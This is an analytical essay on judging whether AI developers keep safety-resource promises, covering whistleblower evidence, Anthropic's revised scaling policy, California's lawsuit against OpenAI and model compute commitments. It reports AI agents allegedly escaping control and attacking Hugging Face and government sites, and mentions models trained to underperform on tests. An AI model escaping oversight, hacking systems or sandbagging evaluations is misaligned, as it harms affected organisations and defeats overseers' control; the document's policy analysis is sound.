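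Dates can rule out a claim that a change to a safety team caused harm. The Hugging Face attack came about two weeks before the reported end of the Preparedness team, so even if the report is accurate, the team's end could not have caused the attack.

### Grading the evidence

How much weight a claim deserves depends on whether the witness saw the events, whether she gives her name, whether the claim is specific enough to be proved false, whether anyone independent supports it, whether there are documents, and how the company answered.

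A repeated claim can be mistaken for a first-hand one. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, repeated the New Yorker's estimate that Superalignment got 1 to 2% of OpenAI's compute, which made the figure better known but added no new witness. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* relied on the same Financial Times report as TNW's article. TNW also cited Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI, but he had left the company in 2024 and could not have seen what happened to Preparedness two years later.

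In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) read about 800 news articles per case to trace 216 alleged frauds at large US companies to whoever first exposed them. They credit the exposure of the energy company Enron to the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

Readers can check whether a named source was in a position to know and what that person might gain. An anonymous source may be just as accurate, but readers have to trust the reporter on both points. Specific claims deserve more weight because they are riskier to make up. OpenAI could refute "the team never got close to 20%" with a budget document, but no document could disprove Leike's remark about "shiny products".

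The company's answer needs the same scrutiny, starting with whether the company denies the actual claim or a slightly different one. Adding up points for the six questions would be a mistake, since one authentic budget document can be stronger evidence than several named witnesses who never saw the budget. The table applies the questions to three reports.

| Question | Unmet 20% pledge | Preparedness dispute | October 2026 dismissals |
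|---|---|---|---|
| First-hand? | Yes, from Leike and people who worked on or with the team | Mostly relayed from the Financial Times | Yes, from all three researchers |
| Named? | Yes on the shortage, no on its size | No named witness to the change | Yes |
| Specific enough to be false? | Yes, but OpenAI never defined the 20% | Partly; "disbanded" has several meanings | Yes on the reasons given; motive is hard to test |
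| Independent support? | Two news investigations, perhaps with shared sources | Little; many articles repeat one report | None for the motive |
| Documents? | The pledge, but no compute budget | None public | No written reasons, according to the researchers |
| Company's answer? | None to Kahn; later restated the pledge without figures | Denied disbanding the team | Denied the motive; alleged misconduct without details |
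| Well supported | The team got much less than it expected | Senior staff divide the work by subject | OpenAI fired them and accused them of mishandling information |
| Still unproven | The exact share | That the team no longer exists | That they leaked secrets, or that OpenAI fired them for safety work |

Documents could settle part of the dispute over the dismissals. In the statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said the three researchers had violated "clear policies". Korbak and colleagues had described the policies for the Hugging Face investigation as unfinished. Dated copies of the rules would show who is right, at least about Korbak's contacts with METR, and OpenAI could probably publish them without revealing anything about its models.

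### Interests on both sides

Every research team at a developer wants more compute, including the teams that build products, so a safety team's complaint proves more if managers refused its requests more often than other teams' requests. If managers granted a third of every team's requests, the safety team was short of compute but wasn't singled out. Kahn doesn't give a refusal rate for other teams, so readers can't make this comparison for Superalignment.

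People who leave also differ from those who stay. A researcher who got the computing chips she asked for has less reason to resign and almost no reason to contact a reporter. Those who stay may be more satisfied, but they may also fear losing their shares or still hope to change the company from inside. A fair assessment of a team would need accounts from both groups.

Some critics have ties to competitors. Dupré notes that when Mira Murati testified that Altman had misled her about a safety review, she was running another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. The lawsuit came from Elon Musk, who also owns an AI company. Murati was under oath, but these ties are still a reason to look for other evidence that supports her account. A move to a rival doesn't always explain criticism, though. Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic and then resigned from Anthropic too, accusing both companies of playing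 with people's lives, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

The researchers OpenAI dismissed also had outside ties. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, and Balesni was a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research. These ties may have made them favor outside access more than their managers did, but they also meant the researchers knew what an evaluator needs to see.

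Reporters benefit from a good story. Dyck and colleagues found that 18% of journalists who exposed a fraud were promoted within a year, compared with 10% of similar colleagues. Only 17 journalists in the study had exposed a fraud, so the difference amounts to one or two people.

The company usually has the most money at stake. In August 2026 ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI's planned share offering could value it at up to $1 trillion. If a story about neglected safety work lowered a $1 trillion valuation by 0.1%, shareholders would lose $1 billion. The story could also put off business customers or help someone who is suing the company. Employees who own shares would lose money too, so a planned share offering discourages them from complaining as well as the company from admitting neglect.

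The company also controls the records and can often choose when to speak. On 1 October, the day the news broke, OpenAI publicly accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information, Forlini reports. Their joint letter appeared a week later, and they wrote that they had not told the media about the dismissals.

### How a complaint changes the odds

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a complaint should change someone's opinion. Suppose a safety team has a 50% chance of being under-resourced, and the chance that someone complains publicly is 40% if it is and 15% if it has enough resources. Out of 200 such teams, 100 would be under-resourced. There would be complaints from 40 of those and from 15 of the other 100. So 40 of the 55 complaints would be justified, and a complaint raises the probability that a team is under-resourced from 50% to about 73%.

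The other 145 teams are silent, and 60 of them are under-resourced, so silence lowers the probability that a team is under-resourced only to about 41%. Silence is weak evidence of adequate resources because, on these numbers, most under-resourced teams never complain in public.

The result depends heavily on how often people complain without good reason. If 30% of well-resourced teams complained, because everyone wants more chips, a complaint would raise the probability only to 57%. A company's denial usually changes the estimate less than the complaint did. Suppose companies deny 80% of justified complaints and 95% of unjustified ones. A denial would then reduce the earlier estimate of 73% to about 69%.

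Non-disparagement agreements make silence even less informative. Suppose they stop three out of four complaints, whether justified or not. Then 10 of the 100 under-resourced teams complain, and about 4 of the others. The probability that a team is under-resourced is still 73% if it complains, but 48% if it stays silent, almost where it started. If people with trivial grievances are more easily deterred than people with serious ones, the probability after a complaint is higher than 73%.

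Several complaints are stronger evidence than one only if the people complaining have separate knowledge. If the same 40% and 15% apply to individual employees, five independent complaints would raise the probability from 50% to over 99%. If four of the five are only repeating what the fifth told them, there is still only one observation, and the probability stays at 73%. Colleagues are usually somewhere in between, because each has seen some things personally but they have also been to the same meetings and discussed them with each other.

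How much complaints prove also depends on how many people don't complain. Suppose that five members of a 25-person team complain, and the other 20 are free to speak but don't. If each member has a 40% chance of complaining when the team is under-resourced and a 15% chance when it is well-resourced, the expected number of complaints is ten in the first case and about four in the second. Five is closer to four, so the probability that the team is under-resourced falls to 11%. But if an agreement stops three-quarters of complaints, the expected numbers fall to two or three and about one, and the same five complaints raise the probability to 97%. Both results are exaggerated if colleagues influence each other, but the difference between them shows why it matters whether the other 20 have signed such an agreement.

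### Whistleblowers in other industries

Employees are important witnesses in other industries too. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 17% of the alleged frauds in their sample, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. They attribute this to employees coming across the relevant information in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to search for it. That should apply at least as strongly to a compute budget, which outsiders never see.

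Among the employees who gave their names, 82% said that because they spoke up, they lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. That percentage comes from a small sample. The study covered 27 employee cases, and 37% of the whistleblowers concealed their identity, which leaves about 17 named people, 14 of whom reported such treatment. In 29% of the named cases there was also a lawsuit over wrongful dismissal, and it was unclear whether the company had punished the employee for complaining or the employee had complained in revenge for being fired.

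More people seem to report fraud when they can be rewarded for it. In health care, where those who report fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with only 14% in other industries. The proportion of frivolous lawsuits was lower in health care, so the rewards apparently did not attract many false claims. A safety researcher who reports a shortage of chips can expect no such payment and may lose her shares. The study also found no sign that the protections for employees in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron scandal, had any effect. A new whistleblower law is therefore not, by itself, a good reason to assume that employees who stay silent are satisfied.

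The sample contains only alleged frauds that came to light and passed several filters meant to remove weak cases. It therefore can't show how many employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet, or how often employees' accusations turn out to be wrong. Replacing the 40% and 15% with real figures would require knowing both.

### When many complaints are a good sign

A company with many complaints may have more problems than its competitors, or its staff may be better able to report them. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. In an earlier version of the study, described in their CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits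 and Settlements* (2018), use of the reporting system that was one standard deviation higher was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

Stubben and Welch think that all companies have problems, and that internal reports let managers deal with them early. Their results fit this explanation, but well-run companies might also be better at encouraging reports and at staying out of court. The companies that used their internal reporting systems most were also more profitable, and those with weaker governance used them less. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, the data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting hotlines. Companies without a commercial hotline may be different.

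The study covers complaints made inside companies, but outsiders judging an AI developer mostly see public ones. IZA World of Labor, which summarises economic research, concludes that encouraging internal reports reduces reports to the authorities, though Stubben and Welch found no clear link in either direction. If IZA is right, a developer with a good internal reporting channel would have many internal complaints and few public ones. A developer whose staff are afraid to complain might have few of either, so the two would look alike from outside.

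The many public complaints about OpenAI are poor evidence that its internal channels work, because some of them, apparently including Leike's, followed internal complaints that had failed. The complaints may still reflect a company where people felt free to disagree. Korbak and colleagues, who had reason to be bitter, praised the openness they had experienced there up to the week they were dismissed.

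A developer could show whether its internal complaint channel works by publishing how many complaints about safety resources it received, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who complained still worked there a year later. Without such figures, a fall in public complaints about OpenAI after October 2026 could mean either that the company had started giving its safety teams what they asked for or that the dismissals had frightened people into silence.

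## What holds a developer to its commitment

Suppose the evidence does show that a developer gave its safety team less than it promised. Outsiders still have to decide what this means for the developer's other promises, most of which they can't check either. The argument for trusting those promises less has four premises:

1. The promise was clear enough for the developer to break it.
2. The developer broke it.
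3. Whatever made the developer break it is still there.
4. The same cause could make it break other promises.

OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute is the obvious test case. Anthropic's promise to pause development, which it withdrew in February 2026, is a useful comparison because the company explained its decision at length.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier developer. A safety framework is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's policy consisted mostly of conditions. For example, if a model could help someone make biological weapons, the company would need stricter safeguards before it continued. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safeguards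 fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception. Its 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the research organisation GovAI. The second version of the policy extended the exception to cases where a rival was about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

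Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards the company will provide whatever its competitors do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over its competitors, and that promise ends if it loses the lead. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

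Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in other situations too, and in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it says it "would strongly consider" doing so. Nobody could show that it had broken that promise. Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. But in July it stopped promising to show the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, so fewer people could notice a difference between the reports and what the company does.

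Anthropic's main reason for the February change was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) also found it harder than expected to tell when a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. One company alone may also be unable to provide some of the safeguards Anthropic once expected to need. The research organisation RAND calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

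Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, describes it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) mainly as a correction of design flaws. He argues that a rigid commitment helps only if the people who wrote it predicted the future well. Otherwise, safety staff spend their time following the letter of a rule that no longer makes anyone much safer. In his view, people should judge each revision by whether it improves the policy, rather than treat every change as suspect.

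His account also shows how a process commitment can bring in resources. The old policy required strong protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Researchers prioritized filters against them largely for that reason, and busy people in many departments had to help. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something like the policy. He saw much less urgency about the requirements for later models, which were distant and barely defined. He has an interest in defending his work, but he also admits he is unsure whether jailbreaks deserved so much effort, and he worries that the company neglected ordinary security.

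Outsiders reacted less warmly. Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every developer's safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive, because they would rather a company admit its constraints than leave in place a promise it won't keep. They still think that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other developers may use it as an excuse.

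Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress. In their most practical criticism, Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for those goals. The policy makes one executive responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources", but it doesn't define "sufficient".

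### Testing the argument

Neither company's promise was entirely clear. OpenAI promised a percentage of its compute but didn't make clear what total the percentage applied to or who would receive the compute. Anthropic stated a rule with an exception that could apply whenever a rival was less careful. People remembered both promises as stronger than what the companies had written, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A vague promise is harder to break, but it gives no reason to trust the company more, since its next promise may be just as vague.

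The cases differ more on whether the company broke a promise. If OpenAI promised the compute to its Superalignment team, it broke that promise by closing the team, and it never announced that it was withdrawing the pledge. Anthropic announced its change and gave reasons. It also wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while less careful rivals continued. Openly changing a commitment is better conduct than quietly failing to keep it, but the practical result may be much the same for a researcher who joined Anthropic because of the promise.

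Companies sometimes have good reasons to change their plans, and one way to judge a reason is whether the company could have foreseen it. Anthropic could hardly have known in 2023 how ambiguous its biological tests would be, but it could have foreseen competition. METR, which developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky, was already asking in 2023 what would happen if cautious companies slowed down and others rushed ahead. Karnofsky also writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. If a company withdraws a promise because of a problem it knew about when it made the promise, outsiders have good reason to trust its next promise less.

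Several of the likely causes remain. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Competition has not eased since then, and it affects every developer.

Short budget periods are another persistent cause of broken commitments. OpenAI reassesses its compute every quarter, so a four-year pledge has to survive 16 reviews. If the pledge had a 95% chance of surviving each review, independently of the others, it would have only a 44% chance of surviving all of them. At 98% per review, it would have a 72% chance. Managers can break a promise without ever deciding to abandon it, by making an exception in one difficult quarter and then another.

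Changes of leadership can weaken or strengthen a commitment. Superalignment lost its most influential defender when Ilya Sutskever was defeated in his power struggle with Sam Altman, and any promise that depends on one executive can fail in the same way. But Mira Murati, who reportedly thought the pledge had never been realistic, has also left OpenAI. Her successors may be more generous to safety teams, although Altman is still in charge.

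Both companies also made promises before they knew what keeping them would require. In 2023, Anthropic left the safeguards for its most dangerous future models largely undefined, and it later concluded that it might be unable to provide them alone. OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to a research programme that had barely begun. Developers will probably keep doing this, since they announce plans for systems that don't exist yet.

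The weakest premise is that the same cause affects the company's other promises. Anthropic did keep an important process commitment in May 2025, when it activated its third level of safeguards for a new model without proof that the model was dangerous. OpenAI held back its largest training run in August 2026 partly because of a rule in its *Preparedness Framework*, though the Hugging Face attack also contributed.

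Anthropic says the cost of those safeguards was reasonable but the cost of later ones may not be. So if a developer breaks a compute pledge, that is a good reason to doubt its other promises that are expensive, fall due years later and are hard for outsiders to check. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that the developer will publish a test report next month, because a report costs little and its absence would be easy to notice.

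### Policies detached from practice

Sociologists call a gap between an organisation's formal policies and its daily work "decoupling". John Meyer and Brian Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), argued that organisations adopt the policies and departments that society expects because these make them look legitimate. If the policies get in the way of the work, the organisation keeps the two apart and avoids close inspection. This can happen without anyone lying, since the people who wrote the policy may believe in it while the people who set the budget have other goals.

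In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), James Westphal and Edward Zajac studied large US companies that had announced plans to buy back their own shares. Some never carried out their plans, and this was more common where top executives had more power over the board. At OpenAI, three of the four directors who voted to fire Altman in 2023 soon left the board, which presumably strengthened his position. Share buybacks are very different from safety research, so the finding is only weak evidence about AI developers. Researchers could also verify the buybacks because companies report them, but no developer has to report its safety compute.

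A company can also follow a policy and achieve little by it. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), call this a separate form of decoupling and think it becomes more common as outsiders demand more audits and reports. A developer could run every safety test in its framework with a team too small to understand the results. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it follows its scaling policy, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could easily overlook a useless test even though it should catch a missing one.

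In Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, the policy requirement was detailed and due soon, and a named officer met regularly with the departments involved. This suggests that such conditions help a developer put its policy into practice. By contrast, OpenAI's compute pledge to its Superalignment team reportedly lacked even an agreed way to measure it.

### Scores on the White House and Seoul commitments

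Starting in July 2023, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as allowing outside testing and reporting their models' limitations. Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded all sixteen in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke each commitment into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each company met them. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

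The companies scored lowest on a promise to invest in protecting their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. This promise is the closest to a resource commitment because it is about investment. But the low scores don't prove that the companies spent little, since companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret and the researchers could credit only public information.

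OpenAI's first place also counts against a sweeping version of the credibility argument, because the company did better than its rivals on a broad set of other promises despite having the best-known unmet compute pledge. However, it may have ranked first because it was better at publishing evidence rather than more reliable at keeping its promises.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. They also promised to assign "sufficient resources" to this work, but again didn't specify an amount. Williams and Freund count twelve companies that now have such frameworks.

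Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure the quality of the written policies, not whether the companies follow them.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its safety practices. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls the case the first brought by a state over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's models. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

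The first of two claims in California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about safety. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its experimental models closely and tested them in secure environments, but did not follow its own internal policies. He also alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

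The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which under California law means something that interferes with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. His examples include agents that allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026.

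California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been brief and harmless.

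The undisclosed incidents may matter more to the first claim than the total does. Reuters reports that in September OpenAI promised to err on the side of transparency about such incidents "even when significance is uncertain". More than 50 undisclosed cases two months later would be hard to reconcile with that promise, unless OpenAI had only just found them or was still investigating them.

In a statement quoted in Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), OpenAI replied that all the major AI developers had found the same problem and that California seemed to be singling one of them out. The company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI has some grounds for objecting, because Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar attacks by their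 models, according to TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı*. But this doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI's own statements were misleading.

OpenAI says it was open with the attorney general's office during the investigation and responded to its requests, but Bonta alleges that it sent little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A judge could settle this disagreement by looking at what the company handed over. Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, the Los Angeles Times reports, so OpenAI's current or former safety staff may supply evidence.

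Bonta wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices. He also wants it to return money it improperly obtained, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead found that each defendant had misled a million customers and counted each one as a violation, they would total $5 billion. The orders could matter more than either sum, because a judge can punish a company that disobeys them.

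Consumer law of this kind can penalize a developer for a misleading safety promise, though it doesn't require the developer to make one. It works best against statements about the present, such as a claim that staff monitor every test. A promise of future compute is harder to challenge because the company can reply that it meant to keep the promise but later changed its plans. The prosecutor would want evidence that executives never expected to keep it, and Murati's reported remark to Leike would be a natural place to start.

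The risk of such lawsuits may also lead companies to be vague. OpenAI's statement that it is "investing significantly more" in safeguards carries much less legal risk than committing to a percentage would.

California can also bind OpenAI more directly, by agreement. In 2025 Bonta cleared the company's restructuring after it signed a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. Bonta could obtain this agreement because OpenAI needed him to clear the restructuring. States rarely have that leverage, and the agreement, as reported, covered a review process rather than an amount of compute or staff.

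### What the law requires

The main AI safety laws mostly require developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to follow what they have published. None of these laws sets a minimum amount of compute, staff or money for safety.

| Instrument | Main duty | Safety resources required | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No amount | Up to $1 million per violation |
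| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar, plus reporting serious incidents within 72 hours | No amount | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeated violations |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the most serious risks of the most capable models | No amount; a voluntary code promises suitable staff, money and compute | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
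| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No known amount | None, because it is voluntary |

SB 53 lets the state enforce a developer's previously voluntary safety framework, so the developer can't quietly ignore it. The developer can still weaken the framework, much as Anthropic did with its pause commitment, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any important change.

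Anthropic's change didn't need that procedure to be lawful if the company's legal duties rest on a different document. Anthropic addresses these laws through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and its scaling policy remains voluntary. Keeping the two separate lets a developer set ambitious goals without risking a fine each time it misses one, but the promises the public knows best may then have the least legal force.

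The laws can still affect resources indirectly, because a developer that has published a plan to test every model for biological risks needs enough specialists and chips to run the tests. But a developer can avoid the expense by promising fewer or easier tests.

The EU's voluntary code comes closest to requiring resources for safety work. A regulator could reasonably ask a signatory for its safety team's compute budget and its record of refused requests. The regulator would then have to decide whether the team's resources are "suitable" without any figure to compare them with. Meta declined to sign the code, so the regulator would have to judge it by the AI Act's more general duties.

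## Writing a resource commitment that outsiders can check

OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge included a percentage and a number of years, but people still disagree about what the company owed. Outsiders can check such a promise only if it states how much of a resource the developer will provide, for which activities, over what period, and what total was used to calculate the amount. It must also state who may change the allocation, who verifies it, and what happens if the developer falls short. *ai companies commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that developers should distinguish their plans from their binding commitments. It also suggests making some commitments conditional on warning signs, since people disagree about the dangers.

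### The 20% pledge, redrafted

The version below takes OpenAI's pledge to mean a fifth of the chips it was running in July 2023, for four years. All the figures are invented. Different types of chips are counted in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

1. Quantity: "We will reserve capacity equal to 10,000 H100 chips running continuously, or 21.9 million H100-hours a quarter."
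2. Base: "This is 20% of the 50,000 H100-equivalents, owned or rented, that we were running on 5 July 2023. Chips on order do not count."
3. Period: "The reserve starts on 1 October 2023 and lasts four years. We will make at least 95% of it available in every quarter."
4. Activities: "The reserve is for research on aligning and overseeing AI systems more capable than people. Product safety training, monitoring and misuse filters do not count. Nor does work that advances capabilities just as much."
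5. Changes: "The head of Superalignment allocates the reserve. Only the board can reduce it, and it must publish its vote and its reasons 90 days before the cut. If the team closes, the board will give the reserve to another safety team."
6. Verification: "An outside auditor will read our compute logs and every request that managers refused, and will publish its findings each quarter."
7. Shortfall: "We will repay missing compute one and a half times over within two quarters. Until then we will not start a training run larger than any we have done before."

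A developer could satisfy the quantity clause with chips that are little use to the team. Ten thousand chips scattered across data centres in groups of 50 can run many small experiments but can't efficiently train one large model, so a better clause would also guarantee a minimum number of connected chips. The conversion rate is another weakness. If an old chip does a third of an H100's work in training but half in running models, counting it as half an H100 overstates the compute it gives a training team by 50%. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for making such accounting harder to game without discouraging companies from reducing risks.

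Publishing the 50,000-chip total would settle what "secured to date" meant, although the company might have left a rented cluster out of the count. It would also protect the company from exaggerated versions of its promise, such as the one in The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, which left out the July 2023 limit. But a fixed amount becomes a smaller share as the company grows. If total compute tripled every year, the 10,000 chips would be 20% of it in the first year and 0.7% in the fourth. A developer could limit this decline by promising the fixed amount or 5% of its current compute, whichever is larger.

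The quarterly minimum stops the company from leaving most of the compute until the final year. The company could still use its 5% allowance every quarter, which over 16 quarters adds up to most of one quarter's compute. It could also deliver much of each quarter's compute in the last few weeks, before the researchers have experiments ready to use it.

Managers might relabel ordinary research to fit the activities clause. For instance, they might present a project to improve a model's performance on long tasks as research on overseeing such tasks. Excluding mixed work limits this, but it could lead researchers to avoid useful experiments that would also improve the product.

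How well the clause on changes protects the team depends on who runs the team and the board. A chief executive could appoint a team leader who never asks for much, or persuade a friendly board to vote for a cut. The 90-day notice period wouldn't prevent the cut, but would give researchers time to object in public or find another job.

If managers know that an auditor will read their refusals, they may discourage people from making requests, as Murati reportedly did when she told Leike to stop pressing for compute. The auditor should therefore interview researchers as well as read the log. A developer that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one, so it would be better for a regulator to choose.

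The repayment clause does little if the company can cancel the pledge. OpenAI could have written the pledge into the contracts of the researchers it was recruiting. A developer today could put the pledge in the safety framework that California law requires it to follow, although it could later amend the framework. The ban on larger training runs is the strongest term here, and a company's lawyers would probably delete it first.

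### How large a share

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, a proposal the economist Gan cites in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Because the proposal was about budgets, a developer could meet it partly through salaries and still give safety researchers less than a third of its chips.

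In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a more recent proposal on the discussion site LessWrong, ptd (2026) asks developers to commit 25% of compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into a single scale. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If the record rose by 15 points a year, it would reach 205 in about two years.

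The 25% comes from nuclear power, where, according to ptd, safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30% of a plant's capital costs. The 205 comes from comparing two disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at roughly $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169. If danger doubles with every 5 points, as ptd assumes, Chernobyl is seven or eight doublings above the hack, which gives a score between 203 and 208.

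ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. The 5-point doubling comes from the length of tasks that models can complete, which isn't a measure of danger. The nuclear comparison is also loose, because engineers know how to build a safe reactor, while much of alignment is unsolved science. ptd doesn't think 25% is enough, but considers it achievable and a useful precedent.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests 25% for safety, as part of a tentative plan to slow AI development by law. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers, which would leave at most 5% for capability research. The table compares these proposals for a developer that starts with 50 units of compute in capability research, 5 in safety research and 45 serving customers. It applies the one-third share from Bengio and his colleagues to compute, although they proposed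 it for budgets.

| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Safety's share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 5 | 45 | 9% |
| A third of research compute | 36.7 | 18.3 | 45 | 33% |
| 25% of all compute, taken from customers | 50 | 25 | 25 | 33% |
| 25% of all compute, taken from capability research | 30 | 25 | 45 | 45% |
| AI Futures Project's minimums | 5 | 25 | 70 | 83% |

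A promise of "25% for safety" could leave capability research unchanged or cut it by 90%. The developer should state in the commitment which activity will lose the compute.

A developer could evade a capability trigger by keeping its strongest model inside the company, where no public index would include it, or by training the model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project proposes that auditors see the test results of internal models, and thinks that further training on the tested tasks would probably reveal hidden abilities.

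### Gan's model of who should pay

Gan asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. He models a single developer with the 50, 5 and 45 split above. The developer's compute doubles every six months, and it takes 18 months to get from AI that can fully automate programming to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. A regulator tries to minimise the probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, but limits how much service customers can lose and how long any capability can be delayed.

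In the model, the risk at any moment is

(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the risk from each month spent at the current level of capability, k is the risk from each step up in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower research adds months of exposure at each level but gives S more time to grow before the next. Half of the learning about safety continues without dedicated compute, for example through studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so tripling that share from 5% to about 15% speeds up learning by only about 36%.

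Moving a unit of compute from capability research to safety cuts the risk by 25% more than taking it from customers, because slowing capability research gives safety knowledge longer to accumulate. But the delay also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need after the 18 months of development. Customers are the better source of safety compute if they could use all of those chips, and capability research is better if they could use none. The two sources are equally good when customers end up with 63.5% of all compute.

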